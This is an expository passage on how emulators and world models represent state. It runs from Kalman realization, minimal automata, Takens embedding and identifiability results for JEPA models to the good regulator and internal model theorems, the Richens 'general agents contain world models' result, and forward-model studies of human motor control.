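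The theorem also requires the constants to stay fixed over time. Kalman warns that when they vary, the same record can have one realization whose state dies away and another whose state grows without bound. For instance, one emulator's variable halves at every step, and its output is that variable. Another's variable doubles at every step, but its output rule divides the variable by 4 at the first step, 16 at the second, 64 at the third and so on, so its output also halves at every step.

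### Finite machines

The corresponding result is easier to see for machines with finitely many states. Two histories count as the same state exactly when no future input distinguishes them. For example, a box might have a button and a lamp that is on when the number of presses so far is a multiple of three. The lamp is off after one press and after two, but these histories count as different states because one more press turns the lamp on only in the second case. One press and four presses count as the same state because no future series of presses would reveal a difference. By this rule the box has three states, even if someone built it with a counter that runs from 0 to 5.

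Edward Moore studied machines from this point of view in 1956. John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved the corresponding theorem in 1957 for machines that accept or reject strings of symbols. The smallest machine with a given behaviour has one state for each class of indistinguishable histories, and it is unique except for the names of its states. The ring emulator with two counts is larger than the smallest machine with its behaviour, since its 64 states reduce to 8.

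Here the box's behaviour determines how many states it has, but not how many variables store them. A builder could store the three states in one variable with three values or in two on/off switches, and there are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ways to assign the states to switch settings. The theorem doesn't determine what either switch represents.

Sorting histories this way requires knowing how the machine would respond to every future input, which nobody knows. If a machine is known to have at most n states, any two states that respond differently can be told apart with at most n − 1 further inputs. Without such a limit, no finite record can rule out that a box that has behaved normally for a million presses will stop at the next one.

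Even someone who knows all of a machine's rules may be unable to work out which state it started in. Moore proved this with a four-state automaton, which *Inexhaustible uncertainty* compares to the uncertainty principle in physics. A simpler machine has the same property. A ball may be in the left drawer, in the right drawer or absent. Pressing "left" permanently lights a lamp if the ball is in the left drawer, but otherwise destroys any ball in the right drawer. Pressing "right" does the same with the drawers swapped. One of the buttons can distinguish any two of the starting states, but no series of presses on a single machine can distinguish all three. With two copies in the same starting state, pressing a different button on each would identify that state. Someone studying an emulator in software therefore has a practical advantage over someone studying one in a brain, because software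 can be copied and restarted.

### States made of predictions

The forecast emulator's two variables concern the present sensor reading and the next one. Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh turned this idea into a general method in *Predictive Representations of State* (2001). They define a test as a series of actions and observations, such as "press the button and see a flash". The test's prediction is the probability of those observations if somebody performs those actions. The state is a list of predictions for a few chosen tests, which is enough to calculate the prediction for every other test.

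Suppose a machine is either sound or faulty and never changes. A sound one flashes on 80% of button presses and a faulty one on 20%, and the two are equally likely at the start. A conventional model would track the probability that the machine is sound. A predictive state representation can track only q, the probability of a flash on the next press, which starts at 0.5. The probability of two flashes in a row is q − 0.16, so after one flash the new q is (q − 0.16)/q, and after a miss it is 0.16/(1 − q). One flash raises q from 0.5 to 0.68, and a miss after that returns it to 0.5. The constant 0.16 is 0.8 × 0.2, so the update rule depends on the flash rates of both hidden conditions, but the model has no variable for the machine's condition.

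Littman and his colleagues proved that if an environment has n hidden states, at most n tests are enough, and every other prediction is a weighted sum of the predictions for those tests. The proof requires a finite number of hidden states and fixed laws. The cart has infinitely many states, so the proof doesn't cover it, although the forecast emulator works on the same principle. A test may have to be several steps long. On the covered ring, the test "move clockwise and see pixel 5 light up" replaces the hidden variable that records which of the two covered cells the arm is in.

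This method is useful because anyone can check from outside what each variable means. But it leaves open which tests to use. For the cart, predictions one and two steps ahead, p + v and p + 2v, would work as well as the pair a and b. The method also doesn't show that there is nothing behind the predictions, since anyone who opened the flashing machine would find it either sound or faulty.

### Recovering the state from one signal

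An emulator can also use past readings. In 1981 the mathematician Floris Takens proved that, in many systems, enough successive values of a single signal determine the whole state. If the state space has m dimensions, 2m + 1 values are enough in almost all cases. The list of values is then the state in different coordinates, and the conversion is smooth in both directions.

For example, a wheel of radius 1 turns by 90 degrees per step, and a sensor reports the height of a mark on its rim. A height of 0.5 is ambiguous, because the mark could be at 30 degrees on its way up or at 150 degrees on its way down. The previous reading resolves this, since it was −0.87 in the first case and 0.87 in the second. The general rule allows for three readings, but two are enough here. *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (Vakalis, 2026) uses this kind of signal to show that the number of sensor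 channels is a poor guide to the number of state variables, since an oscillation arrives through one channel but takes two variables to predict.

The words "almost all" are needed because there are exceptions. If the wheel turned by exactly 180 degrees per step, the readings would be 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 in both cases, and more readings would not distinguish them. Takens's theorem treats this as an exception that a tiny change removes. At 179 degrees per step, the previous reading would be −0.515 in one case and −0.485 in the other. That difference is enough in principle to distinguish the two cases, but a sensor with an error of 0.05 couldn't detect it.

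The theorem assumes no noise and nothing acting on the system from outside. It also requires the state to stay within a bounded, smooth space, the laws to be smooth and reversible, and the signal to depend smoothly on the state. For a cart with a motor, past positions alone are not enough. The record must also include the pushes, because the cart's velocity is the latest position minus the one before, plus the push given in between. Jaroslav Stark later extended the theorem to systems with inputs.

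An emulator that stores only its last few sensor readings and commands may contain complete information about the velocity, even though nobody built in a velocity variable and the emulator may never compute one. Being able to calculate a quantity from an emulator's internal state is therefore weak evidence that the emulator uses that quantity.

### What more input can settle

*Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) defines a faithful model by two conditions. Different states of the world must have different internal codes, and encoding the present state and then predicting must give the same result as letting the world advance one step and then encoding. All three cart emulators meet this definition. So would an emulator whose variables were transformed versions of p and v, provided that p and v could be recovered from them. The definition is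 a sensible standard for prediction, but by design it does not specify which variables the model must use.

No series of pushes, however hard, can distinguish the three cart emulators. Unusual inputs do help distinguish emulators that follow different laws but give nearly the same outputs for ordinary inputs. For example, one pendulum emulator might make the restoring force proportional to the angle, while another correctly makes it proportional to the sine of the angle. The two forces differ by about 0.1% at 5 degrees and by 57% at 90 degrees.

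The inputs can also be too narrow if they always depend on the state. Suppose a driver brakes the cart by always choosing u = −v/2, so the velocity halves at every step. An emulator with the right law, v' = v + u, predicts this. So does one in which friction halves the velocity and pushes do nothing, and so does one with v' = 1.5v + 2u. A record of this braking can't distinguish the three emulators, even if it is a million steps long and covers every speed. A few pushes chosen independently of the cart's speed would distinguish them.

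Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) give a general version of this point in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*. They measure how much the actions vary, given the current state, in the direction where they vary least. If this minimum is zero, training does not determine the effect of some action. If it is small, a model can have a small training error and still be badly wrong about actions that are rare in the data. The largest factor by which the error can grow is inversely proportional to the minimum. For example, if the driver's braking includes a random jitter with a variance of 0.01, the emulator in which pushes do nothing has a mean squared error of 0.01 in its predictions of velocity. When a stationary cart gets a push of size 1, the emulator's squared error is 1, a hundred times larger.

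### Changing one component

An experimenter who can change the numbers stored in the cart emulators can easily tell them apart. At the last step in the table, the velocity emulator holds 4 and 2, and the forecast emulator holds 4 and 6. If the experimenter sets the second number in each to zero and gives no more pushes, the velocity emulator's cart stops, with outputs 4, 4, 4. The forecast emulator's cart jumps backwards and keeps going, with outputs 4, 0, −4.

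This shows which quantity each component represents, which no test of inputs and outputs alone could show. The experimenter could stop the cart in either emulator, but in the forecast emulator this would mean setting b equal to a rather than setting one variable to zero.

In a trained network, interventions may be necessary even to find out where a known variable comes from. Vakalis built an environment in which a model could pick up a variable either from a single frame or, with more difficulty, from changes over time. Vakalis measured how much the training loss rose when each source was unavailable, and predicted that the model would rely on the source whose absence raised the loss more. Instead, the model relied on the single frame even after Vakalis reversed which source's absence raised the loss more. Removing one stream of information at a time from the trained model did reveal the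 source. These were small artificial environments, and Vakalis doesn't claim that a model would always rely on the single frame.

### Assumptions about the hidden variables

Without access to the components, one can rule out mixtures by making assumptions about the true variables. A variable is identifiable if every model that fits the data perfectly contains it, up to some stated ambiguity. Much of this research comes from independent component analysis, whose standard problem is to recover several independent voices from microphones that each record a mixture of them. This works for linear mixing unless the sources have Gaussian (bell-curve) distributions, but if the mixing may be nonlinear, it fails for any distribution without further assumptions.

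*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) illustrates why independence alone isn't enough to recover the original variables, or sources. It plots two independent Gaussian variables as a cloud of points, then rotates each point around the centre by an angle that grows with its distance from the centre. The new coordinates are a spiral mixture of the sources, but they are still independent and Gaussian, so looking for independence can't undo the rotation. Researchers have removed this ambiguity with various extra assumptions. For example, they may assume that the sources' statistics change over time, or that each source depends on its own past. Other assumptions are that labels or a second related signal are available, that each variable influences only a few others, or that somebody intervenes on the sources.

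Several recent papers apply this to the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a type of world model that predicts an internal code for the next observation instead of the observation itself. *Social-JEPA* (2026) points out that if such a model predicts its own codes perfectly, multiplying all the codes by any invertible matrix (the equivalent of Kalman's T) and adjusting the predictor to match leaves the training error at zero.

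LeJEPA is a version that pulls the codes of successive observations together during training, with the added constraint that the codes as a whole must follow a standard Gaussian distribution. Klindt and colleagues prove that if the true variables are independent Gaussians that each drift randomly from step to step, the best possible code is a rotation or reflection of those variables. This is because any curved version of a variable is harder to predict than the variable itself, which rules out the spiral. For example, if a variable's values at successive moments have a correlation of 0.9, its square (suitably rescaled) has a correlation of only 0.81, and the corresponding cubic term 0.73.

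Their result covers variables that evolve separately, whereas the cart's position depends on its velocity. Zhang and colleagues extend it to systems of the form z' = Az + Ba + noise, where a is the action, and recover both the variables and their laws up to a common rotation. Their proof requires enough variation in the actions, as with the braked cart, and variables of roughly similar predictability. If 90% of one variable's variance is predictable and only 70% of another's, then 81% of the variance of the first variable's square is predictable. The square is then more predictable than the second variable, and the proof no longer guarantees that the code contains the second variable undistorted. With 90% and 85%, this problem does not arise, because 81% is less than 85%.

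### Getting rid of the rotation

A rotation still leaves the variables mixed. For example, apart from a change of scale, the sum-and-difference emulator rotates the plane of p and v by 45 degrees and reflects it.

In the cart example, an action that changes the noise in only one variable would exclude this mixture. Suppose each step adds a small random disturbance e to the position and another, f, to the velocity, and that e and f are independent and have equal variance. In the forecast emulator, the disturbance to a is e and the disturbance to b is e + f. These are correlated because they share e, so assuming that each variable has its own independent noise rules out the forecast emulator. It doesn't rule out the sum-and-difference emulator, whose disturbances are e + f and e − f. Their covariance is the variance of e minus the variance of f, which is zero, so they are independent if the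 disturbances are Gaussian. But if an action such as switching to a rough gear makes only the velocity noisier, the covariance is no longer zero while the cart is in that gear. This rules out the sum-and-difference emulator too, leaving only the emulator with p and v.

Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, prove a general theorem of this kind. Under their conditions, a JEPA recovers each true variable separately, though the variables may be in a different order and each may have its own stretched or squeezed scale. The observation must show the whole state, so a position sensor that gives no sign of velocity is not enough. Each variable must have independent noise. For d variables, there must also be 2d + 1 actions that change the variables' behaviour in sufficiently different ways. For the cart, that means five actions whose effects form an invertible 4 × 4 matrix. Ordinary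 pushes fail this test because they change only the expected velocity, so three of the matrix's four rows contain only zeros.

Variation between settings can play the same role as variation between actions. *Meta-iLaD* (2026) studies a hidden quantity that stays constant within a run but differs between runs, as friction might if the cart ran on several tracks. If the settings vary enough, its method recovers the quantity up to order, scale and a constant shift. If the model has more variables than it needs, the extra ones contain only noise.

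### How far to trust the assumptions

None of these theorems identifies the variables from the data alone. In the cart example, assuming independent noise favours p and v only because the disturbances e and f act independently on p and v. If they acted independently on a and b instead, the same assumption would favour the forecast emulator. Klindt and colleagues concede that nobody can tell from observations alone whether the world's hidden variables are Gaussian. They argue that many important quantities are sums of small influences, and that such sums tend towards a Gaussian distribution, but they call this an argument rather than evidence.

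Whether a network recovers an arm's joint angles can depend on how the arm moved during training. Klindt and colleagues trained a network on images of Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, and measured how well the true joint angles accounted for the network's codes on a scale where 1 is perfect. The score reached 0.95 when they drew the angles at random from a Gaussian distribution, but it never rose above 0.5 when the images came from an arm carrying out tasks, although the arm and the camera were the same. The task data broke several assumptions at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop was due to the distribution of the angles.

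Joint angles are also awkward because they wrap around, so 359 degrees is next to 1 degree. The states of an arm with two freely turning joints therefore form the surface of a ring doughnut, whereas a Gaussian cloud has no loops. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) tests codes with several shapes on a robot moving on a flat surface, an object seen from different directions, and an arm with two joints. It concludes that the shape of the code should match that of the true variables, which is reasonable advice if you already know what those variables are like.

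The leftover rotation is harmless for some purposes. Klindt and colleagues prove that a planner gets the same actions at the same cost from rotated variables, provided that its costs don't change under rotation, as when the cost is the distance from a goal. A speed limit, however, applies to a single variable. *DSReg* (2026) points out that a mixture of variables may not be enough for a controller that moves one object or a monitor that watches one factor, even if the mixture contains all the information. On the cart, a speed limiter connected to the second variable would work in the velocity emulator. In the sum-and-difference emulator it would limit p − v instead, and would allow any speed provided that the cart was far enough along the track.

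## What a controller has to model

A speed limiter on the cart needs an emulator that keeps velocity as a separate variable. Most control tasks require less, and a thermostat seems to work without an emulator. Since 1970, however, several researchers have claimed to prove that successful control requires a model. They start from different premises and mean different things by "model", so their theorems don't all support the same conclusion about emulators.

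### The good regulator theorem

The best-known claim is the title of Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. In the paper's set-up, a system is in some random state, a regulator sees the state and responds, and the state and response together determine an outcome. The regulator succeeds if the outcome's entropy is as low as possible. Entropy measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and is zero if the outcome is always the same.

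For example, suppose the arm tip on the ring of eight cells starts in cell 0, and something knocks it one cell clockwise, one cell anticlockwise or not at all, with equal probability. A regulator that detects the knock and always gives the opposite command leaves the tip in cell 0 every time, so the entropy is zero. Suppose instead that after a clockwise knock it selects "anticlockwise" or "hold" at random, with equal probability. The tip then ends in cell 0 with probability 5/6 and in cell 1 with probability 1/6, and the entropy rises to 0.65 bits.

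The proof generalises this example. If a regulator responds randomly to some state and its responses lead to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy by always choosing the response whose outcome is already more likely overall. An optimal regulator's randomness therefore never affects the outcome. It might still choose randomly between responses with the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby call such a regulator "unnecessarily complex". In the simplest optimal regulator, the response is a function of the system's state.

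Conant and Ashby call this function a model and conclude that a brain must model its environment to the extent that it regulates successfully and efficiently. But the function may be constant. If the robot has a "home" command that returns the tip to cell 0 from anywhere, a regulator that always gives this command is optimal and as simple as possible, although its response carries no information about the knock. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* makes this objection and adds that low entropy isn't enough for good regulation, since a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350 degrees Fahrenheit also minimizes entropy.

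Even when the function isn't constant, it takes a state to a command, as a controller does, so it isn't an emulator.

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) calls the original paper's title and summary the most misleading he has seen in mathematics, and repairs the theorem by adding an information bottleneck. Suppose a regulator on a ring without the "home" command sees the knock and has to store something about it before learning which cell to send the tip to. It can't just store a command, because the right command depends on the target. If the possible tasks are varied enough, an optimal regulator that stores no more than it needs has to store a model of the system's state.

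### The internal model principle

Control engineers have a separate theorem, the internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham (1976) set out in *The internal model principle of control theory*. It applies to controllers that bring an error to zero despite outside signals, such as a constant load or a regular vibration, and still do so if the plant's constants change slightly. For linear systems, Francis and Wonham prove that such a controller must use feedback of the controlled variable and contain a copy of the dynamics of the exosystem, the source of the outside signals.

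Suppose a motor has to hold an arm level while a weight pulls it down by 6 degrees, and each unit of push raises the arm by 1 degree. A controller that pushes with half the current error settles at a push of 2, which leaves an error of 4 degrees. A constant push of 6 levels the arm exactly, but if the motor loses a fifth of its strength, the arm sags by 1.2 degrees. A better controller stores its last push and adds half the current error to it. Its pushes are 0, 3, 4.5, 5.25, approaching 6. With the weakened motor they approach 7.5, and the error still goes to zero.

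A controller needs memory because it gets no signal from its feedback when the error is zero, yet must still generate a push against the load. For a constant load, one variable that keeps its value is enough. For an oscillating load, the controller needs two variables that oscillate at the same frequency as the load. *Output Regulation and Internal Model Principle*, a set of lecture notes from KTH in Stockholm, explains that the exosystem that generates such a signal has a fixed frequency but leaves the amplitude and phase open. The controller gets these from its errors.

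Engineers can show the same thing with algebra. They describe each component by a ratio of polynomials in a variable s, and the roots of the denominator give the motions that the component can produce by itself. Let the outside signal be R = a/d, the plant P = p/q and the controller C = c/k. Purdue University's *The Internal Model Principle* (2018) starts from the formula for the error, R/(1 + PC), which becomes

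E = aqk / (d(qk + pc)).

If the signal doesn't die away, the error dies away only if qk contains d as a factor and so cancels it. The plant's q may change slightly, so the designer has to put the factor in the controller's k. For a constant signal, d is s, and a controller with s in its denominator adds up its errors over time, as the controller with the memory does.

This controller models the source of the disturbance, not the arm. It has no variable for the arm's angle or the motor's strength, and it represents the weight only as a number that stays the same until an error changes it. Wonham's *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (2018) restates the principle using only sets and functions, so it no longer depends on linearity. *The Internal Model Principle: A Straightforward Explanation* largely accepts the complaint that this abstract version assumes its conclusion. Whether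 the abstract version is interesting then depends on Wonham's claim that real controllers satisfy its assumptions when they work.

Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that both theorems define "internal model" so loosely that it covers systems that don't use one. He requires a model to make predictions that represent variables in the target system and that the agent can use to guide its behaviour. The remembered push is a borderline case. It settles at the value that balances the load, and the controller uses it, but its only prediction is that the load will stay as it is.

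### Beliefs that an observer attributes

Researchers in artificial life have built many machines that do their job without any apparent model. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that also covers these machines, by changing what it means to have a model. An agent in the paper is any device with internal states, a rule for choosing an action from the current state, and a rule for updating the state from the sensors. An observer decides which combinations of agent state and environment state count as good. The agent is a good regulator if the combination stays good forever from at least one starting point.

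Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can interpret every good regulator as having beliefs about its environment, which it updates consistently as it acts and senses. Their proof uses a set of good combinations of agent and environment states that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. In each agent state, the observer takes the agent to believe that the environment is in one of the states paired with that agent state in the set. Since the combination never leaves the set, the environment's next state always fits the belief attributed to the agent in its next state.

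Suppose the cover hides cells 3 and 4 of the ring again, and the task is to keep the tip under it. One controller has two states, A and B. In A it commands "clockwise" and switches to B, and in B it commands "anticlockwise" and switches to A. If it starts in A with the tip in cell 3, it keeps the tip under the cover forever without using the camera. An observer can say that the controller believes the tip is in cell 3 when it is in state A and in cell 4 when it is in state B.

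Another controller has only one state and always commands "hold". It also succeeds, but its belief never changes. The observer can interpret that belief as "cell 3", "cell 4" or "cell 3 or 4", because the tip never leaves any of these sets. Virgo and colleagues compare a doorstop, whose model is trivial in this way, with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. They argue that the observer chooses the interpretation, but that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real properties of the system.

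This theorem needs far weaker assumptions than the earlier ones, but it gives less information about any particular agent. To use the theorem to learn about a device, one has to know how much the attributed beliefs vary with the device's internal state. Virgo and colleagues leave a measure of this for later work.

### Agents with many goals

A controller with a single task often needs to model very little. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a stronger requirement for agents that can achieve many different goals. They assume an environment with a finite number of states, fixed transition probabilities and at least two actions, in which every state is reachable from every other. They also assume that the agent sees the state and doesn't choose its actions randomly.

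A simple goal is a condition that must hold now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form a chain, such as "reach cell 2, then cell 5", and "or" can join several chains. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest chain. A general agent is one whose chance of success at every goal up to some depth n is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. The definition doesn't restrict how the agent works inside or how it learned. Richens and colleagues define a world model as an approximate table of the probabilities P(s′|s, a) that action a takes state s to state s′, which makes it an emulator.

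They show how to extract the table from the agent's choices. Suppose the ring's motor sometimes slips, so that "clockwise" moves the tip from cell 2 to cell 3 with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves it where it is. To find this number, an experimenter gives the agent an either-or goal. The agent can start with "hold", then try "clockwise" from cell 2 ten times and succeed at most r times. Or it can start with "anticlockwise", make the same ten attempts and succeed more than r times. Its first command shows which option it has chosen, so the experimenter doesn't have to wait for the ten attempts.

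For r = 7, the chance of at most 7 successes is 32% and the chance of more than 7 is 68%, so a perfect agent starts with "anticlockwise". For r = 8, the chances are 62% and 38%, so it starts with "hold". The agent switches at 8 out of 10, so the probability of success on each attempt is near 0.8. With 100 attempts it would switch near 80, giving a finer estimate.

An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 may pick the worse option if that option's chance is at least half of the better one's. It still has to choose correctly at r = 7, where the chances are 68% and 32%, and at r = 9, where they are 89% and 11%. Only at r = 8 can it pick either option, so it switches at 8 or 9.

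In general, the error in the extracted probability is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.8 and goals of depth 101, the error is at most 0.06 for a perfect agent and 0.18 for one with a failure rate of 0.9. At depth 10,001, the bound for the second agent falls to 0.02. So even an agent with only a tenth of the best possible chance of success must encode an accurate model if it maintains that level at very long goals. Rare events are an exception. If P is 0.001, the bound for a perfect agent at depth 101 is 0.0045, more than four times the probability, so a very competent agent may encode almost nothing about an unlikely accident.

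The theorem does not apply to agents whose only goals are about the next step. Such an agent in cell 2 that has to reach cell 3 should command "clockwise" whether this works 60% or 99% of the time. It needs to know which action is best, but not how often that action works. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can extract a useful bound on the transition probabilities from such agents, by constructing an agent whose choices are optimal whatever the value of a given probability.

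They also tested a simplified extraction method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every level of training, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not guarantee that the extracted models would be accurate. The models' average error was still low, and it fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents mastered goals of greater depth n. This suggests that an agent with good average performance may be enough to extract an accurate model in practice, at least in small environments.

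Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" route to general agents. This is correct in the sense that a general agent's choices contain the information in a world model. However, they acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses this information to plan, so it is still open whether the agent meets Thobani's requirement that it be able to use the model's predictions. The agent also doesn't need a full causal model. If two state variables change at the same moment, an optimal agent may have no information about whether one influences the other. But Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent does need causal knowledge if it must adapt to enough changes in the environment itself.

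### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. Its agents may choose randomly, as long as their failure rate is below 0.5. At 0.5 the method stops working, because an agent can toss a coin between the two options every time and still have at least half the best possible chance of success, while its choices reveal nothing.

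Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't randomise. With the slipping motor, the experimenter can ask the agent to choose between succeeding on all of its first seven attempts and failing on the first. A perfect agent chooses the seven successes, because 0.8⁷ is 0.21 and the chance of one failure is 0.2. It wouldn't choose eight successes, because 0.8⁸ is 0.17. From these two choices, the experimenter can work out that the motor's probability of success is between 0.797 and 0.812.

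His theorem also covers agents that can't see the whole state. Even if every camera frame is blank, an optimal agent's choices still reveal how often the motor slips. Cifuentes explains that such an agent can do no better than move at random, which eventually takes the tip to cell 2 as often as the goal requires. The agent uses judgement only in its first command, where it has to know which option is more likely. It may achieve the goal without ever finding out that it has. He adds that the result might fail if slow success counted for less than quick success.

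The oddity arises because the goals are about the tip's real position. If they were about camera frames and every frame was blank, the agent wouldn't have to know anything about the arm. Cifuentes leaves open how much an agent must know when its goals are about observations that show only part of the state. So what a competent agent has to model depends partly on what its goals are about. Similarly, a feedback controller whose target is an image can't aim for a particular cell under the cover.

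The requirement also weakens if some transitions hardly matter. According to *World Models in Pieces* (2026), an agent needs to learn a model of only the important transitions, and its behaviour puts fewer constraints on how it models the others.

### How much detail a task requires

There are several precise ways to decide which details a model can leave out for a given task. To compare them, suppose the ring's motor is reliable again, the cover is off, and the robot gets a reward of 1 for each step the tip spends in cell 0 and 0 for each step it spends elsewhere.

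Two states are bisimilar if every command brings the same reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to the same groups of bisimilar states. Computer scientists developed bisimulation to decide when two processes behave alike. If the robot also has a lamp that blinks without affecting anything else, bisimulation reduces the 16 combinations of cell and lamp to 8. It can't merge any of the cells, because "clockwise" takes the tip from cell 7 to the reward but from cell 1 away from it.

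A homomorphism of decision processes is more flexible because it can also rename the commands separately in each state. Let "closer" mean "anticlockwise" in cells 1 to 3, "clockwise" in cells 5 to 7, and either direction in cell 4. "Farther" means the opposite direction, or either direction in cell 0. Cell 1 then merges with 7, 2 with 6 and 3 with 5, which leaves five states for the distances 0 to 4. These mergers are allowed because the merged states match, as they must, in their rewards and in their transitions to other merged states.

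This five-state model predicts rewards perfectly. From distance 2, the commands "closer", "closer" and "hold" lead to distances 1, 0 and 0 and rewards of 0, 1 and 1, whether the tip started in cell 2 or cell 6. But the model can't draw the camera image, because distance 2 doesn't determine whether pixel 2 or pixel 6 is lit. As Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider note, homomorphisms preserve transitions and rewards but may lose other information. The model fails their definition of faithfulness because cells 2 and 6 share a code.

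The motor can't carry out "closer" either. To turn it into a motor command, the robot has to determine which side of cell 0 the tip is on, except in cell 4, where both directions work. Distance and side together distinguish all eight cells again. The model doesn't have to store the side if the robot can read it from the current camera frame. If a cover hid cells 2 and 6, the robot would have to store the side.

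A robot that has to rely on memory can use an information state, a summary of past observations and commands that is enough to predict the expected reward for each command and the summary's own next value. Unlike a minimal state, it doesn't have to predict everything the sensors will report. On the ring, distance is an information state for the commands "closer", "farther" and "hold", but not for the real commands, because the distance after "clockwise" depends on which side the robot is on.

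A controller can choose the right command with even less than an information state. With the cover back on cells 3 and 4, a blank frame doesn't show whether the reward is three or four steps away, so the frame alone is not an information state. It is still enough to choose a command, because "anticlockwise" is a best command in both cells.

### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, relax the requirements in another way. Planning programs often judge a command by adding the immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state:

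r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) v(s′).

Here v assigns a value to each state, γ is a discount factor below 1, and the sum runs over the possible next states. A model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies and a set of value functions, if this calculation gives the same result with the model as with the environment for every policy and value function in those sets. The model has to get the average value of the next state right, but it doesn't have to predict the next state itself.

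With a discount factor of 0.9, the best achievable values on the ring are 10 in cell 0 and 9, 8.1, 7.29 and 6.56 at distances 1 to 4. From cell 1, "clockwise" takes the tip to cell 2, so the calculation gives 0 + 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29. A model in which the tip jumps from cell 1 to cell 6 gives the same result, because cell 6 is also at distance 2. This model is a very poor emulator of the arm, but it gives correct values as long as value depends only on distance.

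Adding a function that is 1 in cell 2 and 0 elsewhere exposes the error, because the true arm gives 0.9 and the leaping model gives 0. Grimm and colleagues prove that fewer models pass the test as the policies and functions become more varied, until only the true one does. On the ring, functions of distance span five dimensions, and functions of the eight cells span eight. So three more independent functions, such as one each for cells 1, 2 and 3, would be enough to determine the transition probabilities, if the model also has the right rewards and the test covers every command in every cell. MuZero, a game-playing program, plans with a learned model that is not trained to reproduce the board.

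Extra goals can have a similar effect, depending on the goal. If the robot sometimes has to reach cell 4 instead of cell 0, the five-state model still works, because mirror-image cells are also equally far from cell 4. If it sometimes has to reach cell 2, it needs all eight states, because no two cells have the same pair of distances to cells 0 and 2.

### The same choices from different variables

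An agent that can reach any cell on request therefore has to distinguish all eight, and by the theorem of Richens and colleagues, an experimenter can work out from its choices how the tip moves between them. But the experimenter would extract the same table of transition probabilities whether the agent planned with the arm emulator, the pixel emulator or the emulator with two counts. The table describes cells because the experimenter wrote the goals in terms of cells, and the same agents would have produced a table about pixels if the goals had been about pixels.

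The agent might not plan at all. To reveal one transition probability, it only has to answer a short list of either-or questions, and it could look up the answers in a stored table. The probability would not appear in the table, but the experimenter could infer it from the point where the answers change. Cifuentes calculates that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so a table covering every goal is much less plausible. An agent that handles them all with limited memory must compute its answers in some more compact way, but further questions about goals could not show which variables it uses.

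## Which variables the brain's forward models use

Researchers can't copy a person's brain or set one of its variables to zero, so they hide the hand, push on it or change the arm's posture, then measure people's errors and what they have to relearn. These experiments have tested whether the brain has a forward model of the arm, and whether people store what they learn about reaching as directions in space, as joint movements or as something else.

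### Judging the position of an unseen hand

Wolpert, Ghahramani and Jordan (1995), in *Internal Model for Sensorimotor Integration*, tested for a forward model by measuring people's errors in judging where their own hand was. A light let the participant see his arm for two seconds, then went out. He moved his hand slowly left or right along a straight line until he heard a tone, after up to 30 centimetres. He then used a trackball in his other hand to place a cursor where he thought his thumb was. On some trials, motors helped or resisted the movement with a small constant force, which the conference version, *Forward dynamic models in human motor control*, gives as 0.3 newtons. Eight men did 300 trials each.

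On average, the men overestimated how far they had moved. The overestimate grew to 0.9 centimetres after about a second of movement and then slowly shrank. The variance of their estimates also grew for about a second, then levelled off at about 2 square centimetres. A helping force increased the overestimate and a resisting force reduced it, but neither changed the variance.

A Kalman filter with a slightly wrong forward model produces this pattern, in which the overestimate grows and then shrinks a little. Its estimate of the hand's position is accurate when the light has just gone out, so it relies mostly on the forward model at first and more on feeling from the arm later. Suppose (with made-up numbers) that the forward model adds 0.2 centimetres too much at each step, and that feeling from the arm removes 10% of the accumulated error at the first step, 20% at the second, 30% at the third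 and 40% from then on. The overestimate is then 0.18, 0.30, 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32 centimetres over the first five steps, and it approaches 0.30. Without any correction from the senses, both the overestimate and the variance would keep growing. According to Wolpert and colleagues, an estimate based on the senses alone can't account for the effect of the external forces on the overestimate.

The fit is less impressive than it looks, because Wolpert and colleagues built the overestimate into the filter. In the conference version, the filter exaggerates the effect of the motor command by 40% and that of the external force by 60%. They also chose the damping and noise levels by trial and error, but found that the shapes of the curves didn't depend much on these choices. They cite separate evidence that people undershoot when pointing, as they would if they overestimated how far they had moved.

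The experiment supports a forward model but doesn't identify its variables. The filter's state consists of the hand's position and velocity, but by Kalman's theorem, a filter that instead stored any invertible mixture of the two would give the same estimates. Wolpert and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure a participant's internal state directly. They could measure only a function of it, which was where he thought he would see his thumb.

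### Touching your own hand

A forward model can also explain why people find it hard to tickle themselves. If the brain predicts the touch from the motor command, it can subtract the prediction from the sensation. Sarah-Jayne Blakemore, Daniel Wolpert and Chris Frith tested this in 1998 by scanning people's brains while soft foam stroked their left palm. The areas that process touch responded less when the participants moved the foam themselves than when an experimenter did. Part of the cerebellum was also less active when a participant's movement produced a touch than when it didn't.

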